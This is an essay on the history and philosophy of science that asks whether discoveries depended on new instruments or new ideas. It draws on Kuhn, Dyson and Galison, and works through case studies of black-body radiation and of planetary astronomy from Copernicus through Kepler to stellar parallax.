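# Tool-driven and idea-driven advances in the history of science

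## Whether discoveries wait for tools or for ideas: the main accounts

Historians, philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether scientific discoveries depend on new tools or new ideas. Some hold that a field advances when someone builds an instrument that reveals what nobody could observe before, and others that it advances when someone finds a new way of thinking about what everyone could already observe. Astronomy has examples of both. In his 1543 book, Nicolaus Copernicus reworked naked-eye observations to put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions. Galileo, then a mathematics professor at Padua, heard of the spyglass in 1609, built one, and did his decisive work with it within about six months, according to The American Scholar's *Galileo’s Spyglass*. He needed no new theory to see the moons of Jupiter, which Copernicus could not have discovered by thought alone.

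The disagreement bears on how much the speed of past science depended on the speed of thought. Quicker thinkers might have made a discovery decades sooner if all it lacked was an idea, but they would have gained little if it required an instrument that did not yet exist.

### Terms

A *tool* is a physical instrument or laboratory technique that lets people observe, measure or manipulate something they could not before. Some writers use the word more broadly. Alexander Krauss, who has counted hundreds of discoveries, includes statistical and mathematical methods. An *idea* is a concept, theory, explanation or design that someone could reach by reasoning from existing knowledge. Designs count as ideas because a person can work out a machine's plan on paper, provided the parts and materials exist.

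A *tool-driven advance* is a discovery that came soon after a new tool and could not have happened without it. An *idea-driven advance* is a discovery that mainly required a new way of thinking about evidence scientists already had.

The *enabling date* of a discovery is the earliest date at which the tools and data it needed were available. The *thinking gap* is the number of years from the enabling date to the discovery. Niels Bohr, for example, published his model of the hydrogen atom in 1913. He needed the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits, which Johann Balmer had fitted with a simple formula in 1885. He also needed evidence that an atom has a small, heavy nucleus, which came in 1909, when Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that metal foil sometimes bounces alpha particles backward. The enabling date is therefore 1909, and the thinking gap is four years. The gap includes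 the two years Ernest Rutherford took to conclude that the atom has a nucleus, because he reached that conclusion by reasoning.

A thinking gap is an upper limit on the time faster thinking could have saved. If tools had come no sooner, faster thinking could have brought Bohr's model forward by four years at most, and probably by less, because people spent part of that time on further experiments.

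The *testing gap* is the number of years between a correct idea and the observation that confirmed it. Louis de Broglie proposed in 1924 that electrons behave as waves. In 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer in New York, and George Thomson in Aberdeen, saw electrons diffract as waves do, so the testing gap was three years. If someone reaches an idea earlier but the instrument to check it comes no earlier, the testing gap is longer and the date of confirmation is the same.

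Deciding when a discovery became possible requires judging what it needed, and such judgements can differ widely, as they do for the hydrogen atom. The historian of physics Peter Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, compares two philosophers' accounts. Carl Hempel described a progression from fact to theory, in which Anders Ångström mapped hydrogen's spectral lines, Balmer put them in a formula and Bohr explained the formula. Imre Lakatos thought that theorists pursuing their own bold speculations would have deduced the formula without Balmer, with hardly any delay to science. Bohr's later recollection that the whole matter became clear to him once he saw Balmer's formula counts against Lakatos's view.

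Hempel represents the logical positivists, a movement of philosophers that formed in the 1920s. They treated observation as a foundation that only ever grows, while the theories built on it come and go. Lakatos represents their critics in the 1950s and 1960s, who held instead that theory governs what people look for and even what they see. The best known of those critics was Thomas Kuhn.

### Kuhn and the priority of concepts

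Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Matthew Rees (2012) clearly outlines its argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*. A science becomes settled when its members accept an impressive solution as a model for further work. Kuhn called this model a *paradigm*, though he also used the word for the wider framework of assumptions around it, and one reviewer counted twenty-one senses in the book. Under a paradigm, scientists do *normal science*, in which they agree on which questions are worth asking and solve puzzles of a familiar kind. Puzzles that resist solution are *anomalies*. When enough anomalies accumulate, the field enters a *crisis*, in which people begin to doubt the framework and try others. A new exemplary solution ends the crisis, and normal science resumes under the new paradigm.

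Kuhn added that the old and new frameworks are *incommensurable*. Their supporters ask different questions and use the same words in different senses, so there is no neutral standpoint for comparing the frameworks point by point. Kuhn wrote that when people called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved, part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays put.

Copernicus was one of Kuhn's main cases. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well enough for more than a thousand years. By the early sixteenth century, many of Europe's best astronomers thought it was failing at its own traditional problems, and the calendar needed reform. Copernicus then rearranged the material without a new instrument, so readers understandably came away believing that concepts drive science. Kuhn compared a revolution to the moment when a person looking at an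 ambiguous drawing stops seeing a duck and sees a rabbit, though the drawing has not changed.

This emphasis was Kuhn's own. *Practice All the Way Down*, Galison's study of Kuhn's early notebooks and letters, shows that he held the view more than a decade before the book. In 1949 Kuhn told Sándor Radó, a psychoanalyst who hoped to make his own field into an experimental science, that Radó greatly overestimated experiment. Kuhn thought that most progress in physical science before 1750 came from "conceptual reorientation" toward experiences that ancient and medieval thinkers had already considered. In his view, many famous experiments of the period served to persuade sceptics rather than to find anything out, and thought experiments mattered more than physical ones. Two years later he made the same point about Galileo's work on falling bodies. Aristotle had treated speed as a total distance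 over a total time, while Galileo thought of speed at an instant. Kuhn believed that once Galileo had that notion, the laws were bound to be discovered before long.

In the terms above, this is a claim that early modern mechanics had a very long thinking gap. It applies to mechanics more than to science at large, and Kuhn himself limited it to a certain period. In a later essay, collected in *The Essential Tension* (1977), he separated the old mathematical sciences, which people rebuilt in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries largely by rethinking them, from newer experimental ones that depended on apparatus from the start. *Structure* also gives apparatus a role, as in its example of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895, which began when a screen glowed near a cathode-ray tube and Röntgen could not explain it. Anomalies often come from new equipment, but Kuhn wrote little about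 where the equipment came from.

Kuhn's own experience of physics may have influenced his account. According to Galison, Kuhn's doctoral thesis improved a method for calculating the properties of certain metals, using prewar textbooks and theory and no new instruments. He had spent the war working on radar countermeasures, mostly calculating how well jammers would work, away from the laboratories where other physicists were inventing microwave equipment.

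### Dyson's count

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought Kuhn had misled a generation. He was making this case by 1997, and his best-known statement of it appears in a talk in honour of the mathematical physicist George Green, which Rickard has excerpted. Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in the past five hundred years: those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, and quantum mechanics. He counted "about twenty" tool-driven revolutions over the same period. He said that the public notices these less, but that they have done as much for science.

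He also said that people explain old things in new ways in a concept-driven revolution, while in a tool-driven one they discover new things that then need explaining. He thought physicists had been better at discovering new things than at explaining old ones.

The ratio of roughly three to one has lasted a long time but rests on very little evidence. Dyson named two of the twenty, Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules, and said he would not attempt a complete list. He gave no rule for what counts as a revolution. Freud, Newton and Einstein each get one entry, though another counter might split Einstein's work into two or three. Copernicus and Galileo are on different lists although they worked on the same question about the planets, and someone who considered the move to sun-centred astronomy a single revolution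 would have to choose one list for it. The shorter list has so few items that two or three such choices change the ratio a good deal. The ratio should be treated as the impression of a very well-read physicist.

He was also wrong to say in the talk that Kuhn had drawn his idea of a revolution from a single example, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. According to Kuhn's papers, he began in 1947 with the puzzle of how Aristotle could have been so good on biology and so bad on motion. In his 1949 notebooks he returned repeatedly to speed and to Galileo, and for a series of public lectures in 1951 he chose Galileo, Dalton and Lavoisier and deliberately avoided contemporary physics.

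The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar supported Dyson's broader complaint in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* (2010). He pointed to X-ray crystallography and nuclear magnetic resonance, the two techniques from which chemists have learned most of what they know about the shapes of molecules. Both started with physicists who had no biological question in mind. When Dyson returned to the subject in the journal *Science* with *Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* (2012), Jogalekar took the argument further in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*. He could find only four revolutions of Kuhn's kind in the history of chemistry, among them the periodic table and the application of quantum mechanics to the chemical bond, and he judged none of them as sweeping as the great revolutions in physics. His explanation is that molecules are too complicated for anyone to work out their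 behaviour from first principles. It was often easier to crystallise a compound by trial and error and look at it than to predict the crystal's structure.

If Jogalekar is right, whether discoveries wait for tools or for ideas depends on the subject, and a single ratio for all of science hides how fields differ, which is the most important thing to know. Thinking can get ahead of measurement in fields like mechanics, where a good theory can predict a great deal from few assumptions, but it mostly cannot in fields full of particular, unpredictable structures. Jogalekar also reports Dyson's view that tool-driven and idea-driven revolutions alternate, each building on the other.

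### Craft, experiment and instruments

Derek de Solla Price, who held the chair in the history of science at Yale, was one of Dyson's predecessors among historians. He began as a laboratory assistant in 1938 and took his first doctorate in experimental physics. In spring 1983 he gave a lecture called "Of Sealing Wax and String". The Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price* describes its subject as the unsung people "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs. Price died that September, and his article on the same theme, *The science/technology relationship, the craft of experimental science* (1984), appeared the following February. He argued that advances in experimental craft often come before advances in theory. Someone skilled with apparatus finds a way to do something new, frequently while trying to do something else. Researchers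 then apply the technique wherever they can, and the unexpected results force theorists to think again. People who later look only at the theories assume that new ideas started the process.

The steam engine is the standard example of a tool advancing science. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) cites historians who believe that the engine did more for science than science did for the engine. It describes how the engineer John Smeaton, using careful measurement and no theory of heat, built an engine in 1775 that produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 from its predecessors combined, on roughly 60 per cent of the coal. Yet the same history says that the next and larger improvement, James Watt's, drew on the physics of heat. Thermodynamics, the science that is supposed to have come from engines, dates from Sadi Carnot's analysis of 1824, when steam engines had been pumping out mines for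 over a century. Carnot was studying the engine, but his idea plainly did not follow from the engine alone, or someone would have had it much sooner.

Price's claim concerns where new phenomena come from. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a related claim about experiment in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), where he wrote that experiment has a life of its own. He was objecting to the positivists and their critics, who both tended to treat experiments only as tests of theories. People often experiment with no theory to test, or with a theory that turns out to be irrelevant. One of Hacking's examples is the astronomer William Herschel, who noticed in 1800 that filters of different colours let through different amounts of heat, and investigated further with thermometers and a prism. Although no theory had led him to look beyond the red end of the spectrum, he found that the heating continued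 there, where no light was visible.

Hacking also argued that the best reason to believe in an unseen thing is that people can use it. Once physicists can steer electrons and use them to affect something else, it is hard to seriously doubt that electrons exist. He was much less willing to believe in things supported only by theory, and he counted black holes among them.

Galison, the third writer cited on the side of instruments, disagrees with Hacking here. In *Trading Zone*, he supports giving experiment its own life, but without diminishing theory. Theorists are not free to suppose whatever they like, since adding a term to an equation may violate the conservation of charge, and removing one may produce probabilities that make no sense. He points out that black holes follow from the accepted theory of gravity under almost any assumption about the forces inside matter, and that theorists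 had good grounds to accept them whatever experimenters said. In 2015, detectors registered gravitational waves from two merging black holes, which supported the theorists' view.

### What Galison holds

Dyson contrasted Kuhn's book with Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of twentieth-century particle detectors. Galison (1999) outlines the book in *What can particle physicists count on?*, dividing the detectors into two families. In the "image" family, which runs from the cloud chamber through photographic emulsions to the bubble chamber, physicists made pictures of particle tracks, and a single excellent picture could persuade them that a particle existed. In the "logic" family, from the Geiger-Müller counter to the spark chamber and the wire chamber, they counted large numbers of events electronically and argued from statistics. Teachers passed skills to students within each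 family, largely regardless of which theory was in favour, and the families merged only in the last quarter of the century.

The cloud chamber, which atomic physicists came to rely on, grew out of Victorian photography and attempts to imitate the weather in a laboratory. Later detectors used electronics from wartime radar. Faster thinking by atomic physicists would not have sped up any of this work, because other people were doing it for other reasons.

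A reader could easily conclude that Galison ranks tools above ideas. Dyson did, writing that for Galison new tools drive the process of discovery. The reviewer William McKinney reached roughly the same conclusion, finding in the book a picture of physical knowledge as a "technological construction". Galison quotes that phrase in *Author's Response*, his reply to critics.

Galison's theoretical essays rule out that reading. In 1988 he argued that the positivists had put observation at the bottom and theory on top, that Kuhn's generation had reversed the order, and that both had assumed there must be a hierarchy. He proposed instead to treat theory, experiment and instrument-making as three partly independent traditions, each with its own breaks and continuities. A break in one need not coincide with a break in another. He compares the result to a brick wall, which holds together because its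 joints are staggered. He explained that he interspersed the three layers in his diagram so that nobody would think he wanted "a technological determinism" in place of the older hierarchies. In *Trading Zone* he expects "a rough parity among the strata".

His examples show experiment proceeding independently of theory, and theory independently of experiment. When quantum mechanics replaced the older theory in 1926 and 1927, the people who measured spectra and specific heats carried on with the same equipment. In the late 1980s, when high-temperature superconductors were new, experimenters struggled to make the ceramics behave consistently, and theorists could offer them almost no help. In the same decade, string theorists did well working with mathematicians, though no experiment was in prospect.

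Galison was the first to point out a difficulty with this scheme. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders read different journals, go to different meetings and sometimes disagree about what exists. Kuhn had used these same differences to identify communities with incommensurable beliefs. If he was right about such communities, dividing physics into three creates more barriers to understanding, and Galison later conceded that his 1988 model had made the problem worse. His answer is the *trading zone*, a setting in which groups agree on how to exchange things without agreeing on what the things mean. At the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the physicists' general theory of electromagnetism proved too unwieldy for real equipment, and the engineers' radio methods failed at microwave frequencies. The two groups slowly merged the physicists' concepts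 with the engineers' rules for combining circuit elements, and by the end of the war they had a new field.

So Dyson simplified Galison's view. Galison holds that instruments develop on their own timetable, which is a weaker claim than that they set the timetable for the other traditions. This weaker claim is more useful for judging what faster thinking could have achieved. If three traditions move at different speeds, the timing of the next discovery depends on whichever is slowest at that moment, which can only be identified by examining the particular case.

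### The black-body measurements behind the quantum

Quantum theory is a good case to try, since Dyson called quantum mechanics a prime example of a concept-driven revolution and Kuhn wrote a whole book about its origins. The theory began with a problem about heat and light. An object that absorbs all the light falling on it, a *black body*, glows when hot, and the mixture of wavelengths it gives off depends on its temperature and on nothing else. A closed oven with a small hole behaves in almost exactly this way. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a law for the mixture. With *u* for the energy at frequency ν, *T* for the absolute temperature, and *a* and *b* for constants, it reads

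u = aν³ e^(−bν/T).

The law fit the measurements possible at the time, and in 1899 Max Planck, a theorist in Berlin, believed he had derived it from basic principles.

Meanwhile, experimenters in and around the Imperial Physical-Technical Institute, in the same city, were extending the measurements. The institute wanted a reliable standard for the lighting industry. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim built electrically heated cavities and measured their radiation further into the infrared than anyone had before. During 1899 and 1900 they found more energy at long wavelengths than Wien's law predicted. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum reached still longer wavelengths by reflecting the radiation repeatedly from crystals such as rock salt, which reflect only a narrow band of very long wavelengths. This isolated radiation at about 51 micrometres, roughly a hundred times the wavelength of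 green light.

That is where the law fails badly. When ν is small and *T* is large, the exponential in Wien's formula is close to 1, and further heating should hardly increase the radiation. Rubens and Kurlbaum found that it went on rising in proportion to the temperature. Rubens told Planck of this early in October 1900, and on 19 October Planck presented a new formula:

u = aν³ / (e^(bν/T) − 1).

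At high frequencies the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to Wien's. At low frequencies the denominator is nearly equal to bν/T, so *u* becomes (a/b)ν²T, which is proportional to temperature and matches the measurements. For an oven at 1,500 kelvin, Planck's formula gives nearly six times as much energy as Wien's at a wavelength of 51 micrometres, but the two differ by less than one per cent at 2 micrometres, so nobody working only at short wavelengths could have told them apart.

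Planck then had to explain why his formula worked. On 14 December he presented a derivation in which the oscillators in the oven's walls hold energy in portions, or quanta, of size *hν*, where *h* is a new constant of nature.

The quantum followed the decisive measurements by about two months. By the definitions given earlier, this was a tool-driven advance, and the thinking gap was too short for anyone to have saved much time. However, Kuhn argued in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978) that Planck still thought of energy as continuous in 1900, and that others recognised the break with older physics only around 1906. On that dating, the gap was about six years, which is still short.

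The experimenters scarcely figure in Kuhn's book. Allan Franklin, a particle physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, compared them to Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, whose deaths nobody on stage cares about at the end of *Hamlet*. *Theory + Experiment Do Not a Science Make*, by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, quotes his complaint that Kuhn never shows what the measurements were or how anyone obtained them. The omission matters on Kuhn's own terms, even though he could fairly answer that he was writing a history of the theory. He held that revolutions begin with anomalies, and this anomaly did not exist until four people had built the equipment to find it.

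This case was only partly tool-driven. In June 1900, before Rubens and Kurlbaum had their result, Lord Rayleigh argued from the classical theory of heat that radiation at long wavelengths should rise in proportion to temperature. The principles he used were decades old. Applied to all wavelengths, they imply that a hot oven contains infinite energy, which is absurd. A sharp theorist of the 1880s could in principle have worked this out without measurements, and so known fifteen or twenty years earlier that something was wrong with classical physics. But finding the right replacement would have been much harder without the curve that Lummer, Rubens and their colleagues measured.

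Cartwright thinks the debate over theory versus experiment is too narrow. She sees science as a construction set with many kinds of parts, including models, measures, classification schemes and ways of handling data, and she refuses to rank them. For example, Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge tested whether charge comes in units and also helped give the word "electron" a definite meaning, so it is hard to say whether the tool or the idea came first.

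Dyson ended up close to this view, despite his count of revolutions. In a review of a later book by Galison, he wrote of the concept-driven and tool-driven pictures that "both pictures are true and neither is complete." *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces the passage, in which Dyson also calls the difference between the two historians largely one of emphasis. He thought Kuhn wrote as a theorist who takes the data for granted, and Galison as an experimenter who knows how hard they are to get. Dyson was a theorist himself but preferred Galison's view, though he noted that most of his colleagues preferred Kuhn's. His concession somewhat weakens his own ratio of twenty to seven, because a revolution that needed both a new tool and a new idea could be counted as either kind.

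## The telescope and the motion of the planets

Aristarchus of Samos proposed in the third century BC that the earth travels round the sun, and Isaac Newton published the physics that explains its motion in 1687. Astronomers had no telescope for most of the nearly two thousand years in between. They lacked an idea at some steps toward Newton's explanation and a measurement at others.

### From Aristarchus to Copernicus

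Aristarchus's own account of a sun-centred system has not survived, but Archimedes described it and reported that Aristarchus took the stars to be immensely far away. If the earth moves around the sun, nearer stars should appear to shift against farther ones over a year. Nobody in antiquity could see this shift, called *stellar parallax*, so a sun-centred astronomer had to assume that the stars were too far away for it to be visible.

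As far as anyone knows, Aristarchus also had no detailed orbits for predicting where a planet would be. Ptolemy of Alexandria worked these out around AD 150, with the earth at rest in the middle. In his system each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round the earth on a larger circle. A reader who put the sun in the middle instead could have found the layout of the solar system in his figures. The epicycle of Mars is really the earth's orbit, which makes Mars seem to move backward whenever the earth overtakes it. Ptolemy gave the two circles of Mars radii of 60 and 39.5. Their ratio is 1.52, which matches the modern value for Mars's distance from the sun as a multiple of the earth's.

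Copernicus made essentially this conversion in 1543, with observations no better than the old ones. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025), part of a blog series on the history of astronomy, puts the accuracy available to both Ptolemy and Copernicus at about 10 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), or a third of the full moon's width. The obstacle had been people's refusal to suppose that the earth moves, for which they had sensible reasons. Copernicus could not explain convincingly why a moving earth does not leave the birds and clouds behind, and his predictions were not much better than Ptolemy's. But his system explained more, because the order and spacing of the planets follow from the observations once the sun is in the middle.

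### Kepler's eight arcminutes

Johannes Kepler learned the Copernican system as a student and defended it in print in 1596. In the same book, he proposed that the five regular solids, nested between the spheres of the six known planets, fix the number of planets and their spacing. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), with one adjustment for Mercury, everything fit within 5 per cent except Jupiter, and Kepler was delighted. The theory was wrong, but this was hard to tell from imprecise data.

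In early 1600 Kepler went to Bohemia to work with Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who had spent two decades measuring the sky with large, carefully calibrated sighting instruments and no lenses. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (Høg, 2017) gives typical errors in star positions of 25 arcminutes for Ptolemy's catalogue, 20 for the one Ulugh Beg made at Samarkand in 1437, and about 2 for Tycho's. Tycho's planetary positions were seldom wrong by more than 4 arcminutes.

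Kepler first modelled the orbit of Mars as a circle with the sun a little off centre. On the other side of the centre he put a point called the *equant*, from which the planet would appear to move at a constant rate. Ptolemy had placed the centre exactly halfway between the equant and the earth, which he took to be at rest. Kepler instead adjusted the spacing to fit four observations of Mars at opposition, when the earth is between Mars and the sun and Mars lies in the same direction from the earth as from the sun. The resulting model gave directions to within about 2 arcminutes.

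The model gave good directions for Mars but, as *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* explains, put it at the wrong distance from the sun. An astronomer who accepts that the earth moves can find the distance of Mars by triangulation. Mars returns to the same place every 687 days, when the earth is at a different point in its own orbit, and the lines of sight from the earth's two positions cross at Mars. Kepler could correct the distances by moving the centre of the orbit back to the halfway point, but the directions were then wrong by as much as 8 arcminutes.

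Modern algebra shows where the 8 arcminutes came from. Let *e* be the eccentricity, which is the distance of the sun from the centre of the orbit as a fraction of the orbit's radius. Let *M* be the angle the planet would have covered since its farthest point from the sun if it moved at a constant rate. The halfway model and the true ellipse then differ in direction by approximately

(e²/4) sin 2M,

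measured in radians. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) gives Kepler's eccentricity for Mars as 0.0926, which makes the largest difference about 7.4 arcminutes. It occurs at the octants, the points where *M* is 45 degrees or an odd multiple of it. At the ends of the orbit and at the quarter points the difference vanishes.

Ptolemy's data, with errors of 10 arcminutes, would have hidden the discrepancy of 8, and Kepler would have had good reason to keep the circular orbit. Earlier astronomers had also observed the planets mainly at a few moments that suited their theories, whereas Tycho followed each planet around its whole orbit, so Kepler had observations near the octants. Kepler was also lucky to be assigned Mars. Jupiter's eccentricity is about half as large, so by the same formula the discrepancy would have been 2 arcminutes, too small to trust even in Tycho's records.

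Kepler could still have blamed Tycho's measurements, but he trusted them and gave up the circular orbit. By 1605 he had concluded that the orbit of Mars was an ellipse, only about 0.4 per cent narrower than it is long. He published this in 1609, after disputes with Tycho's heirs.

This was a tool-driven advance, although Tycho's tools were made of materials that had been available for centuries. Høg points out that the Landgrave of Hesse's observatory at Kassel reached about the same accuracy at the same time. Both observatories needed money, fine workmanship and a habit of tracking down errors. It is hard to say why nobody managed this in 1400. The delay looks like the result of lacking an instrument, but it may have been partly because nobody yet thought precision was worth paying for.

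### Galileo and Tycho's system

Galileo's telescope magnified about twenty times. In January 1610 he saw four points of light beside Jupiter that changed places from night to night, and concluded that they were moons. Everyone agreed that Jupiter moves, so its moons removed one objection to Copernicus, that a moving earth would lose its moon.

Venus provided stronger evidence against Ptolemy's system, which kept the planet always between the earth and the sun. In that position, it would only ever appear as a crescent from earth. Over several months in 1610, Galileo watched Venus change from a nearly full disc to a half and then a crescent, while its apparent size grew. Venus can look nearly full only when it is on the far side of the sun, so it must go round the sun. *Galileo's Double Star* dates the announcement to December 1610 and stresses that the phases fit Tycho's system as well as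 they fit Copernicus's.

In Tycho's system the earth stands still, the sun circles it, and the other planets circle the sun. The distances and angles between the sun, the earth and the planets are at every moment the same as in Copernicus's system, so no observation of the planets' positions or phases can distinguish the two, however good the telescope. To choose between them, astronomers needed either observations of the stars or a theory of force.

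Early telescopic observations of the stars seemed to support Tycho's view that the earth was at rest. Through an early telescope, stars looked like small discs a few arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). A star the size of the sun that appears 6 arcseconds across should be only about 300 times as far away as the sun, and its parallax should exceed 10 arcminutes, which Tycho could have measured without a telescope. Nobody had observed such a parallax, so either the stars were vastly bigger than the sun or the earth was at rest. According to *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* (2009), the German astronomer Simon Marius understood that the telescopic evidence supported Tycho. Marius had the right instrument and reasoned well, but he lacked a theory of how it affected starlight. The discs were in fact caused by light spreading as it passes through a small opening,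 and George Airy worked out the theory of this only in 1835.

### Newton and the wait for parallax

Newton settled the matter for most astronomers by supplying a theory of force. In 1619 Kepler had published the rule that the square of a planet's period *T* is proportional to the cube of its distance *r* from the sun. A body moving in a circle accelerates toward the centre at a rate of 4π²r/T². If *T*² is proportional to *r*³, this acceleration, and therefore the sun's pull, is proportional to 1/r².

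Newton could test the same rule on the moon. It is 60 earth radii away, so its acceleration toward the earth should be 3,600 times smaller than a falling stone's. The length of the month gives an acceleration of 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches 9.8 divided by 3,600. The test required the size of the earth, which Richard Norwood had measured well in 1637, and an accurate rate of fall, which Christiaan Huygens got from pendulums in 1659. Based on those dates, the thinking gap was at most 28 years. Newton spent much of that time on mathematics, including the proof that an inverse-square force produces elliptical orbits.

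Direct evidence that the earth moves came later. In 1728 James Bradley, who was looking for parallax, found instead that every star shifts by up to 20 arcseconds over the course of a year because the earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive. This shift didn't reveal the distances to the stars, as parallax would have.

Astronomers define a star's parallax as half its yearly shift. Dividing 206,265 by the parallax in arcseconds gives the star's distance as a multiple of the earth's distance from the sun. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel reported a parallax of about 0.31 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni, which put it more than 600,000 times as far away as the sun. That angle is as small as a two-centimetre coin looks from thirteen kilometres, and it is nearly two hundred times smaller than the errors in Tycho's best work.

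Bessel's parallax measurement took some thought. He chose 61 Cygni because it drifts across the sky unusually fast, which suggested that it was close, and he measured it against faint neighbouring stars because small angles are easier to measure accurately than large ones. But Thomas Henderson and Friedrich Struve obtained parallaxes for two other stars within a few years of him, probably because instruments had just become good enough, rather than because all three independently had the necessary insight at the same time. Høg estimates that the accuracy of star positions improved about 5.5-fold per century after Tycho, and astronomers could have done little to speed this up by thinking harder about whether the earth moves.

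### Koyré's reading and the case for instruments

The philosopher and historian Alexandre Koyré, whose studies of Galileo appeared in 1939, thought the scientific revolution was chiefly a change in thought. Linda Hall Library's *Alexandre Koyré* (2019) summarises his view that it was a new way of looking at the universe and more than a result of observation or experiment. Raven (2017), in *Koyré Versus Olschki–Zilsel*, quotes his claim that science is the work of "men who seldom built or made anything more real than theory", and objects that Galileo is now known to have experimented a good deal. Copernicus is the best example for Koyré's view, but Kepler is a poor one because rethinking alone could not have revealed the 8-arcminute discrepancy.

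In *Galileo, Ignoramus*, Blåsjö (2021) argues that Galileo took up experiments and the telescope because he was poor at mathematics. For example, to find the area under a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on a rolling wheel, Galileo cut the shape out of thick paper and weighed it. He concluded that the area was close to, but not exactly, three times the wheel's. Gilles de Roberval proved in 1634 that it is exactly three times. But this was a problem in geometry, where a proof was available, and Jupiter's moons could not have been discovered by proof.

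At the other extreme, Krauss (2023), in *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation*, calls the invention of the microscope and then the telescope the "key spark" of seventeenth-century science. Spectacle makers built both with no research in mind, so Krauss reasons that the discoveries that followed must be an effect of the instruments. This argument works for Jupiter's moons but not for the main line of planetary theory, because Copernicus published 65 years before the telescope was invented and Kepler found his ellipse three years before it, using naked-eye data. Krauss also counts calculus among the new tools, although it is an idea by the definitions used here. He sees no reason why scholars could not have made the same changes in method in the eleventh or thirteenth century. If that is true, much of the progress depended on people rather than on lenses.

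### Harwit's survey of cosmic discoveries

The astronomer Martin Harwit tried to settle the question for astronomy by listing cases. His book *Cosmic Discovery* (1981) dates 43 cosmic phenomena, from stars and planets, known since antiquity, to gamma-ray bursts, found in 1973. According to his summary in *Physicists and astronomy* (1981), 14 of the 43 were discovered between 1954 and 1979, the great majority of them within five years of the introduction of the technique that made them possible. None of the 14 depended on an instrument more than 25 years old. Discoveries followed new techniques more slowly in earlier centuries, though Galileo's first telescopic results were in print within 18 months of the earliest recorded description of a spyglass.

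Harwit told a workshop in 1983 that about half of the discoveries were unexpected. The proceedings, Kellermann and Sheets's *Serendipitous Discoveries in Radio Astronomy*, record the argument that followed. Robert Wilson and Kenneth Kellermann suspected that the five-year pattern was partly an artefact of studying only 25 years. Harwit replied that discoveries had already fallen off sharply five to ten years after a technique arrived. Jesse Greenstein thought the list reflected fashion, and Harwit largely agreed. Another participant pointed out that an old telescope with a new spectrograph is effectively a new instrument, so the age of the equipment depends on what one counts.

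Geoffrey Burbidge's objection bears most directly on thinking gaps. Some quasars, which are extremely bright and distant sources, were listed in catalogues of variable stars long before anyone knew what they were. Harwit conceded that detecting something is different from recognising it. His dates generally mark recognition, so they do not show how long the evidence had been available.

Later counts by radio astronomers mostly support his view of the role of surprise. In *The Exploration of the Unknown*, Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues found that 11 of 17 key radio discoveries did not result directly from theory. Kellermann and Bouton (2023), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, add that predictions sometimes delayed discoveries by discouraging observers from looking.

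A larger limitation is the choice of what to list. Almost all of the 43 entries are things or kinds of radiation in the sky, though the list also includes the expansion of the universe. It leaves out the motion of the earth, the ellipse and gravity, and Harwit treats theoretical discoveries separately, as following a different timetable. A survey made up mostly of new objects was almost certain to favour new instruments. It is good evidence about how astronomers find things, but it offers little evidence about how they come to understand them.

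The discovery of the microwave background, a faint radio glow left over from the early universe, only partly fits his pattern. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it by accident in 1965, as often happens with a new instrument, while trying to explain noise in a sensitive horn antenna at Bell Laboratories. But Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted the glow in 1948, and in 1961 E. A. Ohm, another Bell engineer, had measured about 2 degrees of excess noise with the same kind of antenna. From then until 1965, the discovery was delayed mainly because nobody connected the measurement to the prediction.

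### The gaps for heliocentrism and elliptical orbits

For heliocentrism, the enabling date is about AD 150, when Ptolemy's figures became available, and the thinking gap is nearly 1,400 years. This is an upper limit for the usual reason and also because, for much of that time, few people had both Ptolemy's book and the training to use it. Having more astronomers might therefore have helped as much as having quicker-thinking ones. The testing gap was 185 years if Bradley's result counts as confirmation, and 295 if only parallax does. If someone had proposed Copernicus's system in Ptolemy's lifetime and instruments had improved no sooner, the wait for parallax would have been almost 1,700 years. Kepler's ellipse would still have had to wait for measurements as good as Tycho's.

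The thinking gap for elliptical orbits was about ten years. Mars comes to opposition roughly every 26 months, and observing it around its whole orbit takes some fifteen years of oppositions, so Tycho's series, which began in 1580, was probably sufficient by 1595. Kepler found the ellipse in 1605, though for the first half of that decade he had not yet seen the data. He worked it out for Mars and extended it to the other planets with very little checking, because he believed that nature is harmonious. The testing gap was 26 years. An independent test came on 7 November 1631, a year after Kepler's death, when Pierre Gassendi in Paris projected the sun's image through a telescope and saw Mercury cross it on the day Kepler had predicted.

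## The microscope and the germ theory of disease

The microscope is about as old as the telescope, but it took much longer to benefit medicine than the telescope took to benefit astronomy. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant, saw bacteria in 1676. Two hundred years later Robert Koch, a German country doctor, showed that one kind of bacterium causes anthrax. The *germ theory of disease*, which doctors came to accept between the 1860s and the 1880s, holds that microbes cause infectious diseases and that each disease has its own microbe. The two-century delay arose either because people failed to think through what Leeuwenhoek had seen or because they needed further tools.

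### Early germ theories

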